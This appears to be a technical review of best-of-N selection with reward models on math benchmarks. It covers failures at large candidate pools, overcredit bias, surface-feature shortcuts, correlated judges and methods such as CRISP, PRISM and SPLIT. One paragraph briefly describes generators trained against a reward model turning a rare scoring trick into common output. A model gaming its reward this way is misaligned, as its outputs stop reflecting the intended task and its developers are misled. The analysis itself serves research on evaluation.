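Success peaks at 18 candidates, and with 127 or more it falls below the accuracy of a single attempt. The reward model is equally accurate at every pool size. A small pool usually contains none of the wrong solutions that the model overrates, so the result depends on how it ranks the others, which it does well. A pool of 100 contains at least one overrated solution 84% of the time, and one is enough to make the system return a wrong answer.

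Pairwise accuracy is a better guide for small pools than for large ones. If p is the chance that a single candidate is correct and A is the pairwise accuracy, adding a second candidate changes the chance of selecting a correct solution by p(1 − p)(2A − 1), which is positive whenever A is above 50%. In *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026) show that for large N, the outcome depends on whether the highest score among correct solutions or the highest score among wrong ones grows faster as the pool grows.

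Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, describe the same effect by rank. Let u be a solution's position in the generator's range of scores for a problem, from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top, and let Q(u) be the chance that a solution at that position is correct. Then

success = ∫ Q(u) · N · u^(N − 1) du, from 0 to 1.

The factor N · u^(N − 1) shows where the winner is likely to come from. The winner is in the top 1% of the range 8% of the time with eight candidates, 47% of the time with 64 and almost always with 1,000. Gui and colleagues prove that the success rate can fall as N grows only if Q falls somewhere as the score rises. They also prove that if two reward models differ only in the top 0.1% of the range, their success rates can differ by at most 0.8 percentage points with eight candidates, but by up to 63 points with 1,000. A test with a small pool therefore can't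 rule out a failure in a larger one.

### Which errors cause a decline

Whether Q falls depends on the scoring errors. Gui and colleagues first treat a score as the solution's true quality plus a random error that is independent of that quality. If the errors follow a normal distribution, selection keeps improving as N grows. If extreme errors are much more common than in a normal distribution, accuracy eventually falls back to that of a random choice, because a very high score then mostly indicates a very large error.

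Normally distributed scores can also produce a decline if they vary more for wrong solutions than for right ones. Yano and colleagues work out roughly when this happens. If right solutions have the higher mean score and wrong ones have the larger standard deviation, the best wrong score catches up with the best right one at about

N = exp( (difference in means)² / (2 · (difference in standard deviations)²) ).

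With means 1.5 apart and standard deviations of 1.0 for right solutions and 1.5 for wrong ones, the formula gives about 90 candidates. Lowering the standard deviation for wrong solutions to 1.25 raises this to about 66 million. The formula is approximate and leaves out the share of correct candidates, but it shows that a small change in the spread of scores can delay the decline until the pool is far larger than any realistic one.

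Yano and colleagues then used six general reward models to score the pools that Brown and colleagues had published, which contain 10,000 solutions for each of 2,878 problem-generator pairs. Some of the problems came from GSM8K and MATH. Correct solutions scored higher on average, but the scores of incorrect ones often varied more. As the number of candidates grew, selection accuracy often rose more slowly than coverage, and in some settings it stopped rising or fell.

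### Declines and plateaus in mathematical tests

Cobbe and colleagues suggest that OpenAI's 2021 reward model did worse with more than 400 candidates because the risk of finding wrong solutions that it scores highly eventually outweighed the benefit of a wider search.

*From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) reports a larger fall when a general reward model chose among solutions from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. On GSM8K, accuracy peaked at 79.3% and dropped to 71.5% with 512 candidates. On MATH-500, it dropped from 11.5% to 8.5%. Accuracy on GSM8K also rose and then fell with two other small reward models, which have about 0.6 and 1 billion parameters. None of the three specialises in mathematics, so a strong mathematical reward model might do better.

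Majority voting plateaus for a different reason. In Iyengar's analysis of the 128 MATH problems from Brown and colleagues, the accuracy of voting over Llama-3-8B-Instruct solutions stayed near 43%, far below the 98% coverage. With enough candidates, the vote on each problem settles on the generator's most common answer. Accuracy then equals the share of problems on which that answer is right, and more candidates can't change it.

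In the same data, the generator solved an average problem 27% of the time, but it almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems. In large pools, most of the new coverage comes from problems like these, on which correct solutions are very rare. These problems also have the lowest precision ceilings, so a reward model is least reliable where more sampling adds the most coverage.

### Guided search

A reward model can also score solutions while the generator is still writing them. *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (Yu, Li and Wang, 2025) tests a search in which the generator writes several versions of the next step, the reward model scores the partial solutions, and only the highest-scoring ones continue. This can save computation by abandoning bad solutions early, but it can also discard every partial solution that would have led to the right answer.

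They compared this search with independent sampling, using fine-tuned Mistral and DeepSeekMath generators with 7 billion parameters. They measured coverage among the finished solutions, so the results exclude errors in choosing the final answer. With a process reward model on GSM8K, search was over 20 percentage points ahead when each method produced one solution. It was already behind at 16 solutions and trailed by about 5 points at 32. With an outcome model on MATH, independent sampling overtook search at four solutions and led by about 20 points at 32. Search fell behind even though it generated eight versions of each step for every solution it kept.

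The loss was greater on harder problems. With DeepSeekMath and the outcome model, search at 32 solutions was 3 points behind on the easiest level of MATH and 24 points behind on the hardest. The gap on the hardest level was 33 points when the training data included no problems of that level.

To find out why searches failed, Yu, Li and Wang used hard Monte Carlo labels to mark each partial solution as valid or not. In 77% to 89% of the failed searches, depending on the generator and the test, selection had discarded all the valid partial solutions at some step. In the rest, the generator had failed to produce a valid one. Lucky completions can make these labels wrong, so the share of failures attributed to selection may be somewhat too high.

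Another result supports the diagnosis. Choosing partial solutions partly at random, while still favoring higher scores, kept a valid one more often than always choosing those with the top scores. On MATH with DeepSeekMath, the improvement was 2.8 to 6.1 points, and it was largest when the scores had the least influence on the choice.

### Problems that need more attempts

A solution that passes a check is more likely to be a false positive if many earlier attempts failed. Rao, Yu and colleagues measured this in *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026), using an answer key as the check. They sampled up to eight solutions per problem from Qwen3-8B and grouped the problems by how many attempts it took to get both a matching and a non-matching answer. Three people with doctorates in mathematics then examined 100 solutions with matching answers from each group, without knowing which group each came from.

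| Attempts needed | Flawed, according to people | Flawed, according to DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Flawed, according to Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 28% | 11.8% | 6.7% |
| 3–4 | 35% | 18.4% | 9.5% |
| 5–8 | 49% | 24.4% | 12.6% |

With 100 solutions per group, the difference between 28% and 35% could be due to chance, but the rise to 49% is too large for that. Only one person examined each solution, so the exact percentages are uncertain. Both language models found the same trend but far fewer flaws, which suggests they missed many errors.

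The precision ceiling explains the trend. Suppose a solution with bad reasoning still matches the answer key 10% of the time. On a problem where half of all attempts match, about 11% of the matches have bad reasoning, compared with about 78% on a problem where only one attempt in eight matches. The check is equally accurate on both problems, and the share is higher on the second because sound solutions are much rarer there.

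These false positives don't lower best-of-N accuracy because their final answers are right. The same arithmetic applies to a reward model that accepts wrong final answers, but those errors do lower accuracy.

### Why more judges may not help

One apparent remedy is to have several models judge each candidate and accept it if most of them do. This works well if their errors are independent. If each of three judges accepts 90% of correct candidates and 10% of wrong ones, a majority will accept 97.2% of the correct candidates and 2.8% of the wrong ones. When 10% of candidates are correct, this raises the precision ceiling from 50% to 79%.

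Real judges often make the same mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39. Nine such judges provide about as much information as

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, while independent errors would have produced less than one such case. The task was a language task and not mathematics, so the exact correlation may not carry over.

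If judges share enough errors, adding more of them can even lower precision. Let T₁ and F₁ be the shares of correct and wrong candidates that one judge accepts, and let T and F be the shares that a majority of several judges accepts. Iyengar proves that the majority has a lower precision ceiling than the single judge exactly when

F / F₁ > T / T₁,

that is, when the majority vote increases false acceptances by a larger factor than true ones.

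In an example from Iyengar's paper, 60% of wrong answers are convincing and fool each judge 75% of the time, while the other 40% fool each judge only 5% of the time. A single judge therefore accepts 47% of the wrong answers. A majority vote of very many judges accepts 60% of them, because it accepts every convincing wrong answer and none of the others. If each judge accepts the same 90% of correct answers, the vote also accepts 90%. With 40% of candidates correct, replacing the single judge with the vote lowers the precision ceiling from 56% to 50%.

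Iyengar also analysed the verdicts of eight language models on solutions from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, and simulated repeated judging by assigning each call to a randomly chosen judge. On MATH-500, going from one call to a majority of nine raised the acceptance of correct answers from 93.1% to 95.5% and that of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4%. Acceptance of wrong answers rose more in proportion, and the precision ceiling fell on 61% of the problems. However, the average ceiling stayed almost the same, and success changed by no more than 0.3 points. A third of all the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges, so further calls mostly repeated the same mistake.

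On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, extra calls did help. A majority vote of nine calls accepted a quarter fewer wrong answers and 7% more correct ones than a single call. Success rose by 1.2 points with four candidates and by 4.8 points with 64. The benefit of more judges therefore depends on the judges and the questions, so a developer has to measure it on labelled examples.

### Rankings that keep improving

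Selection does not always get worse with more candidates within the range that researchers test. OpenAI's 2023 process reward model extended its lead over majority voting as the number of candidates grew, up to 1,860 per problem.

Gui and colleagues also looked for declines and found few. They had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct generate 256 solutions for each problem in MATH-500 and GSM8K, and scored them with four reward models. When the input included both the problem and the solution, no decline was statistically reliable. The one clear decline came when the reward model Tulu-3 8B scored MATH-500 solutions without the problems. Accuracy then peaked at four candidates and was 6 points lower with 256. A control that kept the usual prompt format but masked the problem showed no reliable decline, so the change of format may have contributed.

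They then examined published pools of 32 candidates, using 13 reward models on five tasks, including MATH. In six of the 65 combinations of model and task, all on programming tasks, the highest-scoring eighth of candidates contained a smaller share of correct solutions than the whole pool.

These results are compatible with the declines, because a high score can remain a good sign of correctness throughout the range of scores that a pool reaches. In a very large pool, success on a problem depends on whether the highest-scoring solutions are correct. A reward model can give its highest scores to correct solutions on one problem and to incorrect solutions on another, so adding candidates raises success on the first and lowers it on the second. The average over a test set rises as long as the gains outweigh the losses.

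Training OpenAI's 2023 model on convincing wrong solutions probably helped, because it corrects errors at the top of the score range, which matter most in large pools. The 2021 model was trained on randomly sampled solutions, in which such errors are rare. It was also much smaller and was trained using only final answers, so comparing the two models does not isolate the effect of choosing convincing wrong solutions.

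The strength of the reward model may explain the conflicting results on GSM8K too. Yu, Wu and Block tested small reward models on it, while the two that Gui and colleagues discuss in detail have 4 and 8 billion parameters. Yu, Wu and Block also drew twice as many candidates as Gui and colleagues. A curve that rises up to 256 candidates could still fall with more, and Gui and colleagues warn against extrapolating it beyond the pool of candidates that produced it.

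### Why training against the score presses harder

Training a generator to earn high scores puts more pressure on the reward model than selection does. Best-of-N selection can return only what the generator already writes. If the generator produces a misleading solution once in a million attempts, a pool of 100 contains that solution at most about 0.01% of the time, however high its score. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives log N − (N − 1)/N as an upper limit on how far selection can shift the output from the generator's usual solutions. This limit is 3.6 for 100 candidates and only 5.9 for 1,000. Reinforcement learning has no such built-in limit, and it keeps sampling from the changed generator, so a rare trick can become common, as it did with MiniMax's M2. Sampling more solutions to build training data can also make the trained model worse. Rao and colleagues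 trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on pairs of right and wrong solutions, labelled with an answer key. With 16 attempts per problem they obtained three times as many pairs as with two, but the trained model averaged 20.7% on five mathematical tests instead of 21.7%.

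## Which wrong solutions score too high

In a large pool, one overrated wrong solution can outscore every correct one and be selected. Many of the wrong solutions selected this way give an answer that almost no other candidate reaches. Others contain a plausible false step or correctly solve a slightly different problem. Reward models also miss more errors in subjects their training did not cover.

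### Rare wrong answers

*Fixing the Broken Compass* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2025) tested two outcome reward models, ArmoRM and Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, and two process reward models, Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B and Skywork-o1-PRM-7B, on MATH-500. Four open generators with 3 to 14 billion parameters produced the candidate solutions. With ten candidates per problem, best-of-N selection usually gained less than five points over majority voting. With the smallest generator, Qwen2.5-3B, all four reward models did worse than majority voting.

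The researchers then looked at the wrong candidate that each of the two Skywork models scored highest on each problem. On most problems, fewer than five candidates in the pool shared that candidate's final answer, even when the pool held 128. Common wrong answers rarely had the top score. In the cosine example, a single candidate that ends at, say, 118 would be more of a concern than the five that end at 28.

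Some of this pattern would appear even if a reward model's scores didn't depend on how common an answer is. Suppose 60 of 128 candidates are wrong, 20 of them share one answer, and the other 40 are spread over answers with one or two candidates each. If the reward model scored wrong candidates at random, the highest-scoring one would have a rare answer two times out of three. So counting how often the top wrong candidate has a rare answer doesn't by itself show that rarity raises a score.

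An experiment by Li and colleagues with sampling temperature, which controls how random the generator's choice of tokens is, gives some further support. As they raised the temperature, best-of-N accuracy fell steadily, while the accuracy of the vote and the coverage stayed about the same until the temperature was very high. The correct candidates were still in the pool, but the reward model picked them less often. The wrong answers also became more scattered as the temperature rose, so more of them were rare.

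Li and colleagues hypothesize that the problem comes from the training data. Reward models train mostly on pairs of a right and a wrong solution, and these pairs cover only a small part of what a generator can write. A large or high-temperature pool contains more solutions unlike anything in the pairs. Scores for these unfamiliar solutions may be too high or too low, and selection favors the ones scored too high. Li and colleagues did not test this directly, which would have required retraining a reward model on rare wrong answers and checking whether the problem shrank.

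### Losses on easy problems

The same study sorted the MATH-500 problems by how often Qwen2.5-3B solved them in ten attempts. Level 1 contains the problems it solved nine or ten times, and level 5 those it solved once or never. Each method then chose among 128 candidates.

| Level | Problems | Majority vote | Outcome model | Process model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (easiest) | 163 | 98.8% | 99.4% | 88.3% |
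| 2 | 83 | 98.8% | 92.8% | 71.1% |
| 3 | 56 | 80.4% | 69.6% | 78.6% |
| 4 | 65 | 49.2% | 58.5% | 53.8% |
| 5 (hardest) | 133 | 5.3% | 17.3% | 21.8% |
| All | 500 | 65.4% | 67.8% | 62.2% |

The process model got 40 fewer problems right than the vote on the two easiest levels and 25 more on the two hardest. On an easy problem, a pool might contain 120 right candidates and eight wrong ones. The vote then picks the right answer, but best-of-N selection fails if any one of the eight outscores all 120.

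Sorting problems by how often the generator solves them exaggerates the contrast, because a vote almost always succeeds where the generator usually does. The differences shrink but remain when problems are sorted by the difficulty ratings that come with MATH. On the easiest problems, the vote was right 93% of the time, the outcome model 86% and the process model 79%. On the hardest, the figures were 37%, 38% and 46%. How far the process model falls behind the vote on easy problems also depends on the test set. On GSM8K, it was only 1.4 points behind on the easiest level and 4.6 points ahead overall.

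### CRISP

Li and colleagues designed a method called CRISP (Clustered Reward Integration with Stepwise Prefixing) to reduce these failures. It works in rounds:

1. Generate 16 solutions and group them by final answer.
2. If they all reach the same answer, return it without using the reward model's scores.
3. Otherwise, add up the scores within each group, after putting them on a common scale.
4. Take the best solution from each of the top one or two groups, keep its opening steps, and have the generator complete them in new ways.
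5. Group all the solutions again and repeat, for up to three rounds. Return the best solution from the top group.

CRISP adds up the scores of candidates that reach the same final answer, which protects against rare wrong answers but does little against a common error that scores moderately well. To illustrate with invented scores, suppose three candidates reach the correct answer, 152, and score 0.60 each, while a single candidate reaches 118 and scores 0.95. Best-of-N selection returns 118, but CRISP would favour 152 because its total is 1.80. If the five candidates that reach 28 score 0.40 each, however, their total is 2.00, and CRISP would favour 28, which is wrong.

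On MATH-500, the results depended heavily on the reward model.

| Generator | Reward model | Majority vote | Best-of-32 | CRISP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | process | 64% | 61% | 76% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | outcome | 64% | 65% | 70% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | process | 57% | 62% | 67% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | outcome | 57% | 47% | 49% |

In the last row, CRISP did better than best-of-N selection but worse than the vote. It was also two points below the vote on GSM8K with the same pair of models. The gain in the first row is the most secure. Over five runs, CRISP averaged 76.8%, compared with 71.4% for the best alternative, a tree search.

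Grouping contributes less to CRISP's gain than completing whole solutions does. In a test with the process model, accuracy fell from 78% to 75% without grouping, and to 72% when the researchers replaced the completion of whole solutions with a search that generates one step at a time. Much of CRISP's success therefore comes from writing better candidates rather than choosing better among a fixed set. Training the generator to reason at length helped even more. A version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained this way on DeepSeek-R1's output reached 88% on MATH-500, compared with 79% for CRISP with the same base model.

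### How a surface feature becomes part of the score

A reward model can learn to score a feature that merely tends to accompany good answers. *RRM* (2024), a paper on general reward models, notes that if the better answer is longer in 80% of the training pairs, a model that only counts tokens ranks 80% of them correctly.

If the longer answer is better in 80% of training pairs, a reward model can lower its Bradley–Terry loss by scoring longer answers higher. A model that gives both answers the same score has a loss of 0.69 per pair. If it scores the longer answer 1.39 points higher, it assigns a probability of 0.8 to that answer being better, and the average loss falls to 0.50. Only the pairs in which the shorter answer is better count against this shortcut, so if the data contain few of them, training may never remove it. The same reasoning applies to tidy formatting, a confident tone or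 a round final number, although length is the easiest feature to measure.

To find out whether clearer writing raises the score of a wrong solution, a tester can rewrite the solution in clearer prose, keep the error, and compare the two scores. Someone has to check that the rewrite did not correct the error or otherwise change the mathematics. Any increase then comes from the writing. The increase harms selection only if the rewritten solution now outscores correct ones, so the test should include correct solutions in the same style.

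### Plausible wrong steps

For PRMBench, a test of step checking, language models wrote wrong steps of particular types, and people checked them. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* reports how often several models judge the steps in this test correctly.

| Model | Right steps accepted | Wrong steps caught |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 95.4% | 30.7% |
| ReasonEval-7B | 95.5% | 21.2% |
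| ThinkPRM-7B (writes critiques) | 83.3% | 50.9% |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 82.9% | 58.2% |
| GenPRM-7B (writes critiques) | 52.3% | 73.9% |

Process models give high scores to wrong steps that look plausible, which the paper calls overcredit bias. The two models that only output scores show it most clearly. GenPRM has the opposite fault and rejects almost half of the right steps.

The proposed explanation is that the training data contain too few wrong steps. Most labelled steps in PRM800K are right, because even a wrong solution usually contains several sound steps before its first error. A model that judges each step separately can reduce its loss by leaning towards "right" when unsure. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B had different training data, but any dataset that stops at the first error has at most one wrong step per solution.

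The paper's remedy, PRISM (Precision Ranking for Improved Step Modeling), applies the Bradley–Terry loss to pairs of possible next steps, one right and one wrong, that follow the same earlier steps. This loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so a general tendency to rate steps as right no longer reduces it.

PRM800K supplied about 26,000 such pairs. To get more, the researchers took a later step from the same solution and treated it as a wrong next step. In the cosine problem, for example, stating the final answer would be a wrong continuation of the first step. This raised the total to about 220,000 pairs without new human labels. Training then moved from easy pairs to harder ones, but it left out pairs in which the model already scored the wrong step higher. Those pairs are the clearest cases of the bias that PRISM is meant to correct, so leaving them out may limit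 its effect.

| Training of Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | Wrong steps accepted | Right steps rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 69.3% | 4.3% |
| Separate judgements on the enlarged data | 67.0% | 6.0% |
| Pairs from PRM800K only, easy to hard | 60.6% | 7.2% |
| PRISM | 47.1% | 12.7% |

The second row shows that extra data alone hardly helped when the model judged each step separately. The pairs made from later steps account for more than half of PRISM's improvement, but also for most of the increase in correct steps that the model rejected, plausibly because many of those later steps are true and only come too early.

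A stricter threshold on the original model would also have caught more wrong steps. The paper compares the two models across a range of thresholds and finds that PRISM has the better balance of errors. On ProcessBench, however, the overall score barely changed. It rose by 0.6 on GSM8K and fell by 0.2 on MATH and 1.9 on OlympiadBench, as PRISM found more errors but accepted fewer correct solutions. The paper also reports that using PRISM's scores to weight a vote among candidates improved answers by up to 33%, though the MATH-500 part of that test used only 100 problems.

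### Solutions that fit a different question

Suppose a generator misreads cos 568° as cos 586° and makes no other mistake. It reduces the angle to 226° and answers 134. Every step is valid, so only a comparison with the question exposes the error. A reward model that ignores the question would give this solution a high score.

In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) tested how much reward models depend on the question. They removed it, replaced it with another problem's question, or changed its numbers at random. They also cut out half of the solution's steps. The table gives the accuracy of best-of-N selection averaged over MATH-500, GSM8K, OlympiadBench and Minerva Math. The Skywork process models chose among 16 candidates from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, and the two Llama reward models chose among eight candidates from a 1-billion-parameter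 Llama generator.

| Input to the reward model | Skywork, 1.5B | Skywork, 7B | Llama, outcome | Llama, process |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question and full solution | 66.5% | 67.4% | 35.2% | 33.0% |
| No question | 66.1% | 67.2% | 32.2% | 31.1% |
| First half of the steps missing | 65.5% | 66.4% | 32.2% | 30.8% |
| Second half of the steps missing | 64.6% | 64.5% | 32.6% | 29.7% |
| Another problem's question | 65.4% | 64.7% | 24.0% | 23.2% |
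| No selection | 64.4% | 64.4% | 24.8% | 24.8% |

Removing the question lowered the Skywork models' results by less than half a point. Xu and colleagues conclude that reward models mainly judge whether a solution is coherent, and that the role of understanding the problem "is overstated".

The figures support a narrower conclusion. With the Qwen generator, selection gained only two or three points, so changing the input could not lower the score by much more than that. With the Llama generator, removing the question eliminated 3.0 of the outcome model's 10.4-point gain. A solution also usually repeats the problem's numbers and goal, so a model can often infer the question from it. Many errors are also visible without the question, such as the false identity cos θ = cos(180° − θ).

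The models do use the question when they have one. When it was replaced with another problem's question, the two Llama models did slightly worse than no selection, and the larger Skywork model lost nearly all its gain. Changing only the numbers in the question affected the scores even more than replacing the whole question, especially on GSM8K. A reward model that compares the numbers in the solution with those in the question might catch the misread 586°. The experiment doesn't measure how often it would, because the researchers altered the questions and did not test solutions in which the generator had misread them.

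### New exams

A reward model can still rank solutions well when the problems are new but of a familiar kind. Lightman and colleagues tested their 2023 models on recent exams, including the AP exams that American high-school students take for university credit, with 100 candidate solutions per problem.

| Exam | Problems | Majority vote | Outcome model | Process model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP Calculus | 45 | 80.0% | 68.9% | 86.7% |
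| AP Chemistry | 60 | 71.7% | 68.9% | 80.0% |
| AP Physics | 45 | 82.2% | 77.8% | 86.7% |
| AMC 10 and 12 | 84 | 32.8% | 49.1% | 53.2% |
| All | 234 | 61.3% | 63.8% | 72.9% |

The process model scored highest on every exam, including chemistry and physics, although its step labels covered only mathematics. The outcome model beat the vote overall only because of the AMC problems, and it did worse than the vote on all three AP exams. With 45 to 84 problems per exam, the individual scores are uncertain, but the process model's lead is consistent. Lightman and colleagues say only that the process model can tolerate "a modest amount of distribution shift", meaning a modest difference between training and test problems.

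### Harder problems

Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, asked whether a reward model can rank solutions to problems harder than any it has trained on. They trained both generators and reward models on MATH problems of difficulty levels 1 to 3 and tested them on all five levels. The reward models learned from a mixture of PRM800K's step labels and final-answer labels. The table gives the accuracy with 1,024 candidates per problem when both models have 34 billion parameters.

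| Problems | Majority vote | Weighted vote | Best-of-N |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levels 1–3 | 68.5% | 74.4% | 67.4% |
| Levels 4–5 | 26.4% | 32.6% | 27.0% |

The weighted vote gained about six points over the plain vote on both groups, so the scores helped the vote as much on the harder problems as on the easier ones. Best-of-N selection gained almost nothing on the hard problems and lost a point on the easy ones. The scores were good enough to improve a vote but not to pick one candidate from a thousand, which fits the earlier finding that a weak reward model's highest scores are its least trustworthy. Sun, Yu and colleagues also suspect that their comparatively weak base model, Llemma, contributed to this result.

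The reward model's size made a large difference. When the 34-billion-parameter reward model chose among solutions from a 7-billion-parameter generator, best-of-N accuracy on the hard problems was 26.0%, compared with 19.2% for the vote. With the sizes reversed, best-of-N accuracy was two points lower than the vote's.

The researchers expected some success because checking a solution is often easier than finding one, and because a hard problem breaks down into smaller steps. A level 5 solution may need more steps and a cleverer idea, but many of its steps use the same kinds of algebra as level 2 solutions, so a reward model that has learned to check those steps can reuse the skill. The researchers found a similar effect in programming, where a reward model trained only on introductory tasks raised the share of interview-level tasks solved from 3.3% with one candidate to 10.7% with 16.

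### Other kinds of reasoning

The skill carries over much less well to other subjects. *LSR-Ben* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test with the same task as ProcessBench. Its 3,595 solutions come from 15 language models and cover four sciences and five kinds of logical reasoning. Three annotators checked each solution.

| Model | ProcessBench | LSR-Ben average | Mixed logical reasoning |
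|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 73.5 | 26.5 | 27.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 78.3 | 37.4 | 36.7 |
| VersaPRM, 8B | 51.5 | 34.1 | 41.0 |
| GPT-5.5, prompted | 72.7 | 50.1 | 60.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, prompted | 79.8 | 55.4 | 52.3 |
| Gemini-3.8-flash, prompted | 83.4 | 63.8 | 69.0 |

On mixed logical reasoning, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B accepted 90.5% of the correct solutions but found the first error in only 23.0% of the flawed ones. On abductive reasoning, which asks for the cause that best explains an observation, it found the first error in 4.5% of the flawed solutions. The model's mistakes here are mostly missed errors, as with the plausible wrong steps in PRMBench.

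LSR-Ben is harder for every model in the table, so narrow training does not explain the whole drop. But DeepSeek-V3.2 leads the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model by 1.5 points on ProcessBench and by 18 points on LSR-Ben. VersaPRM, whose training data extend beyond mathematics, is 22 points behind Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B on ProcessBench and 7.6 points ahead on LSR-Ben. Both comparisons suggest that training on mathematics alone causes part of the drop.

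Four of the best process models missed 67% of the errors that came from false outside knowledge, such as a wrong fact about biology, while four of the best prompted language models missed 29%. Training a reward model on mathematics does little to teach it such facts, but that cannot fully explain the missed errors, because the process models also missed 55% of calculation errors, which they should be best at catching. The prompted models more often reported an error before the first real one, so combining the two kinds of model might help if their mistakes differ enough.

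The good results on new exams and harder problems are compatible with those on LSR-Ben because the tests and the reward models differ. The problems in the two earlier studies stayed close to the training subject. Lightman and colleagues also used the same generator for training and testing, while LSR-Ben uses solutions from 15 models, many of them newer than the reward models. Their base model was GPT-4, a general model that had learned chemistry and physics before it was trained on any step labels, whereas Qwen's process models start from a base that specialises in mathematics.

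The two earlier studies also tested how well models choose between solutions, while LSR-Ben, like ProcessBench, tests how well they find errors, which depends on a threshold. A model that accepts 90.5% of correct solutions and finds 23.0% of errors may have a threshold too lenient for logic problems. Its low score is strong evidence that it would be poor at locating errors in logical arguments, but weaker evidence about how well it would choose between several arguments.

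## Choosing an answer from unreliable scores

A reward model that overrates some wrong solutions can still improve a system's answers if the developer allows for its errors. The developer has to choose a rule for turning scores into an answer, decide how many solutions to generate, find out which scores are reliable, and decide when the system should return no answer.

### Top score, majority vote or weighted vote

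In an invented example, a generator writes five candidate solutions to one problem. Three reach the answer 14, with scores of 0.62, 0.58 and 0.55. One reaches 12 and scores 0.91, and one reaches 10 and scores 0.30. A score-weighted vote adds up the scores of the candidates that reach the same answer.

| Rule | 14 | 12 | 10 | Answer returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest score | 0.62 | 0.91 | 0.30 | 12 |
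| Majority vote | 3 | 1 | 1 | 14 |
| Score-weighted vote | 1.75 | 0.91 | 0.30 | 14 |

The better choice depends on how often wrong solutions score as high as 0.91. Suppose that scores near 0.9 are ten times as common among right solutions as among wrong ones, and scores near 0.6 are twice as common. If the scoring errors are independent, the one high score multiplies the odds for 12 by 10, and the three middling scores multiply the odds for 14 by 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. The scores alone slightly favour 12, but the three-to-one vote could easily make 14 the better choice. If the reward model almost never gave 0.9 to a wrong solution, the factor for 12 might be 50, and 12 would be the better choice. If the three candidates that reach 14 share a mistake, their scores are not independent and together multiply the odds for 14 by less than 8.

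The developer can also choose a rule between a plain vote and taking the top score by raising each score to a power before adding up the scores for each answer. A power of zero gives a plain vote, and a very high power selects the answer with the top score. In the example, squared scores still favour 14, by 1.02 to 0.83, while cubed scores favour 12, by 0.75 to 0.60. The scale of the scores also matters. Adding ten to every score leaves the ranking unchanged, but the totals become 31.75 for 14 and 10.91 for 12, which is almost the same as a plain vote.

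No rule for choosing an answer did best in every experiment. Lightman and colleagues tried weighting the votes by the scores from OpenAI's 2023 process reward model, but this "did not noticeably improve performance". Choosing the solution with the highest score from that model already beat the majority vote easily. With the weaker reward model of Sun, Yu and colleagues, the weighted vote did better than both the majority vote and choosing the highest-scoring solution.

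Li and colleagues, whose CRISP method also adds up scores by answer, tested the rules on 12 combinations of generator, reward model and test set. The weighted vote beat the plain vote in seven, tied in two and lost in three. On average, it gained 1.8 points over the plain vote, while choosing by top score gained 1.1. The weighted vote never lost more than 4 points to the plain vote, but choosing by top score once lost 10, so weighting mainly limited the damage from a poor reward model.

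Weighting the vote by score lowers accuracy when the right answer is rare among the candidates. Kim and colleagues found that it lowered the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B on all five of their mathematical test sets. In one problem they describe, only one of 16 candidates was correct. A small reward model scored it highest, but it lost the weighted vote because no other candidate gave the same answer. This fits the earlier finding that voting works best on easy problems, while choosing the top-scored candidate works best on hard ones.

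A weighted vote also relies on a program that recognises when two answers are equal. On Omni-MATH, Kim and colleagues' weighted vote chose the correct answer 32.1% of the time when SymPy, a program for symbolic algebra, compared the answers. With a rougher comparison that agreed with SymPy 89% of the time, accuracy fell to 30.1%.

If the reward model gives verdicts as well as scores, the system can instead return a random accepted candidate. Iyengar compared this rule with picking the top score from Weaver, a system that combines many weak reward models and judges. On MATH-500, the candidate with the top Weaver score was correct 86% to 93% of the time, depending on the number of candidates, compared with about 81% for selection by judges' verdicts. On GPQA's science questions, it was correct only about 43% of the time, compared with 46% to 49% for selection after a single judge call per candidate.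 A developer therefore has to compare the rules on labelled problems like those the system will be used on.

### Planning from a small pilot

The same labelled problems can help decide how many candidates to draw. In a pilot, the developer runs the generator and the reward model on some problems with known answers. Suppose 50 problems with 16 candidates each give 320 right solutions and 480 wrong ones, and the reward model accepts 288 of the right ones and 48 of the wrong ones. The estimated true-positive rate is 288/320 = 90%, and the estimated false-positive rate is 48/480 = 10%. The developer can then use the success formula behind the precision ceiling to predict the result for any number of candidates.

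Pooled rates can mislead because problems differ in difficulty and reward models often make more mistakes on some than on others. Iyengar's planning method, SPLIT, therefore estimates how success rates vary across problems. A problem with no correct solution in 16 attempts still gets an estimated success rate above zero. If the starting estimate from the other problems is equivalent to 0.5 correct solutions and 1.5 incorrect ones, the estimated success rate is 0.5/(0.5 + 1.5 + 16), or 2.8%.

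SPLIT also estimates how often two generators fail on the same problems and how often repeated judge calls repeat a mistake. These estimates matter when deciding whether to add a second generator. Mixing Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B on MATH produced a gain of 1.6 points. SPLIT had predicted 2.4, while assuming that the two models fail independently gave a prediction of 5. SPLIT compares the combinations of generators, candidates, judge calls and acceptance thresholds that fit a given budget, and picks the one with the highest predicted success.

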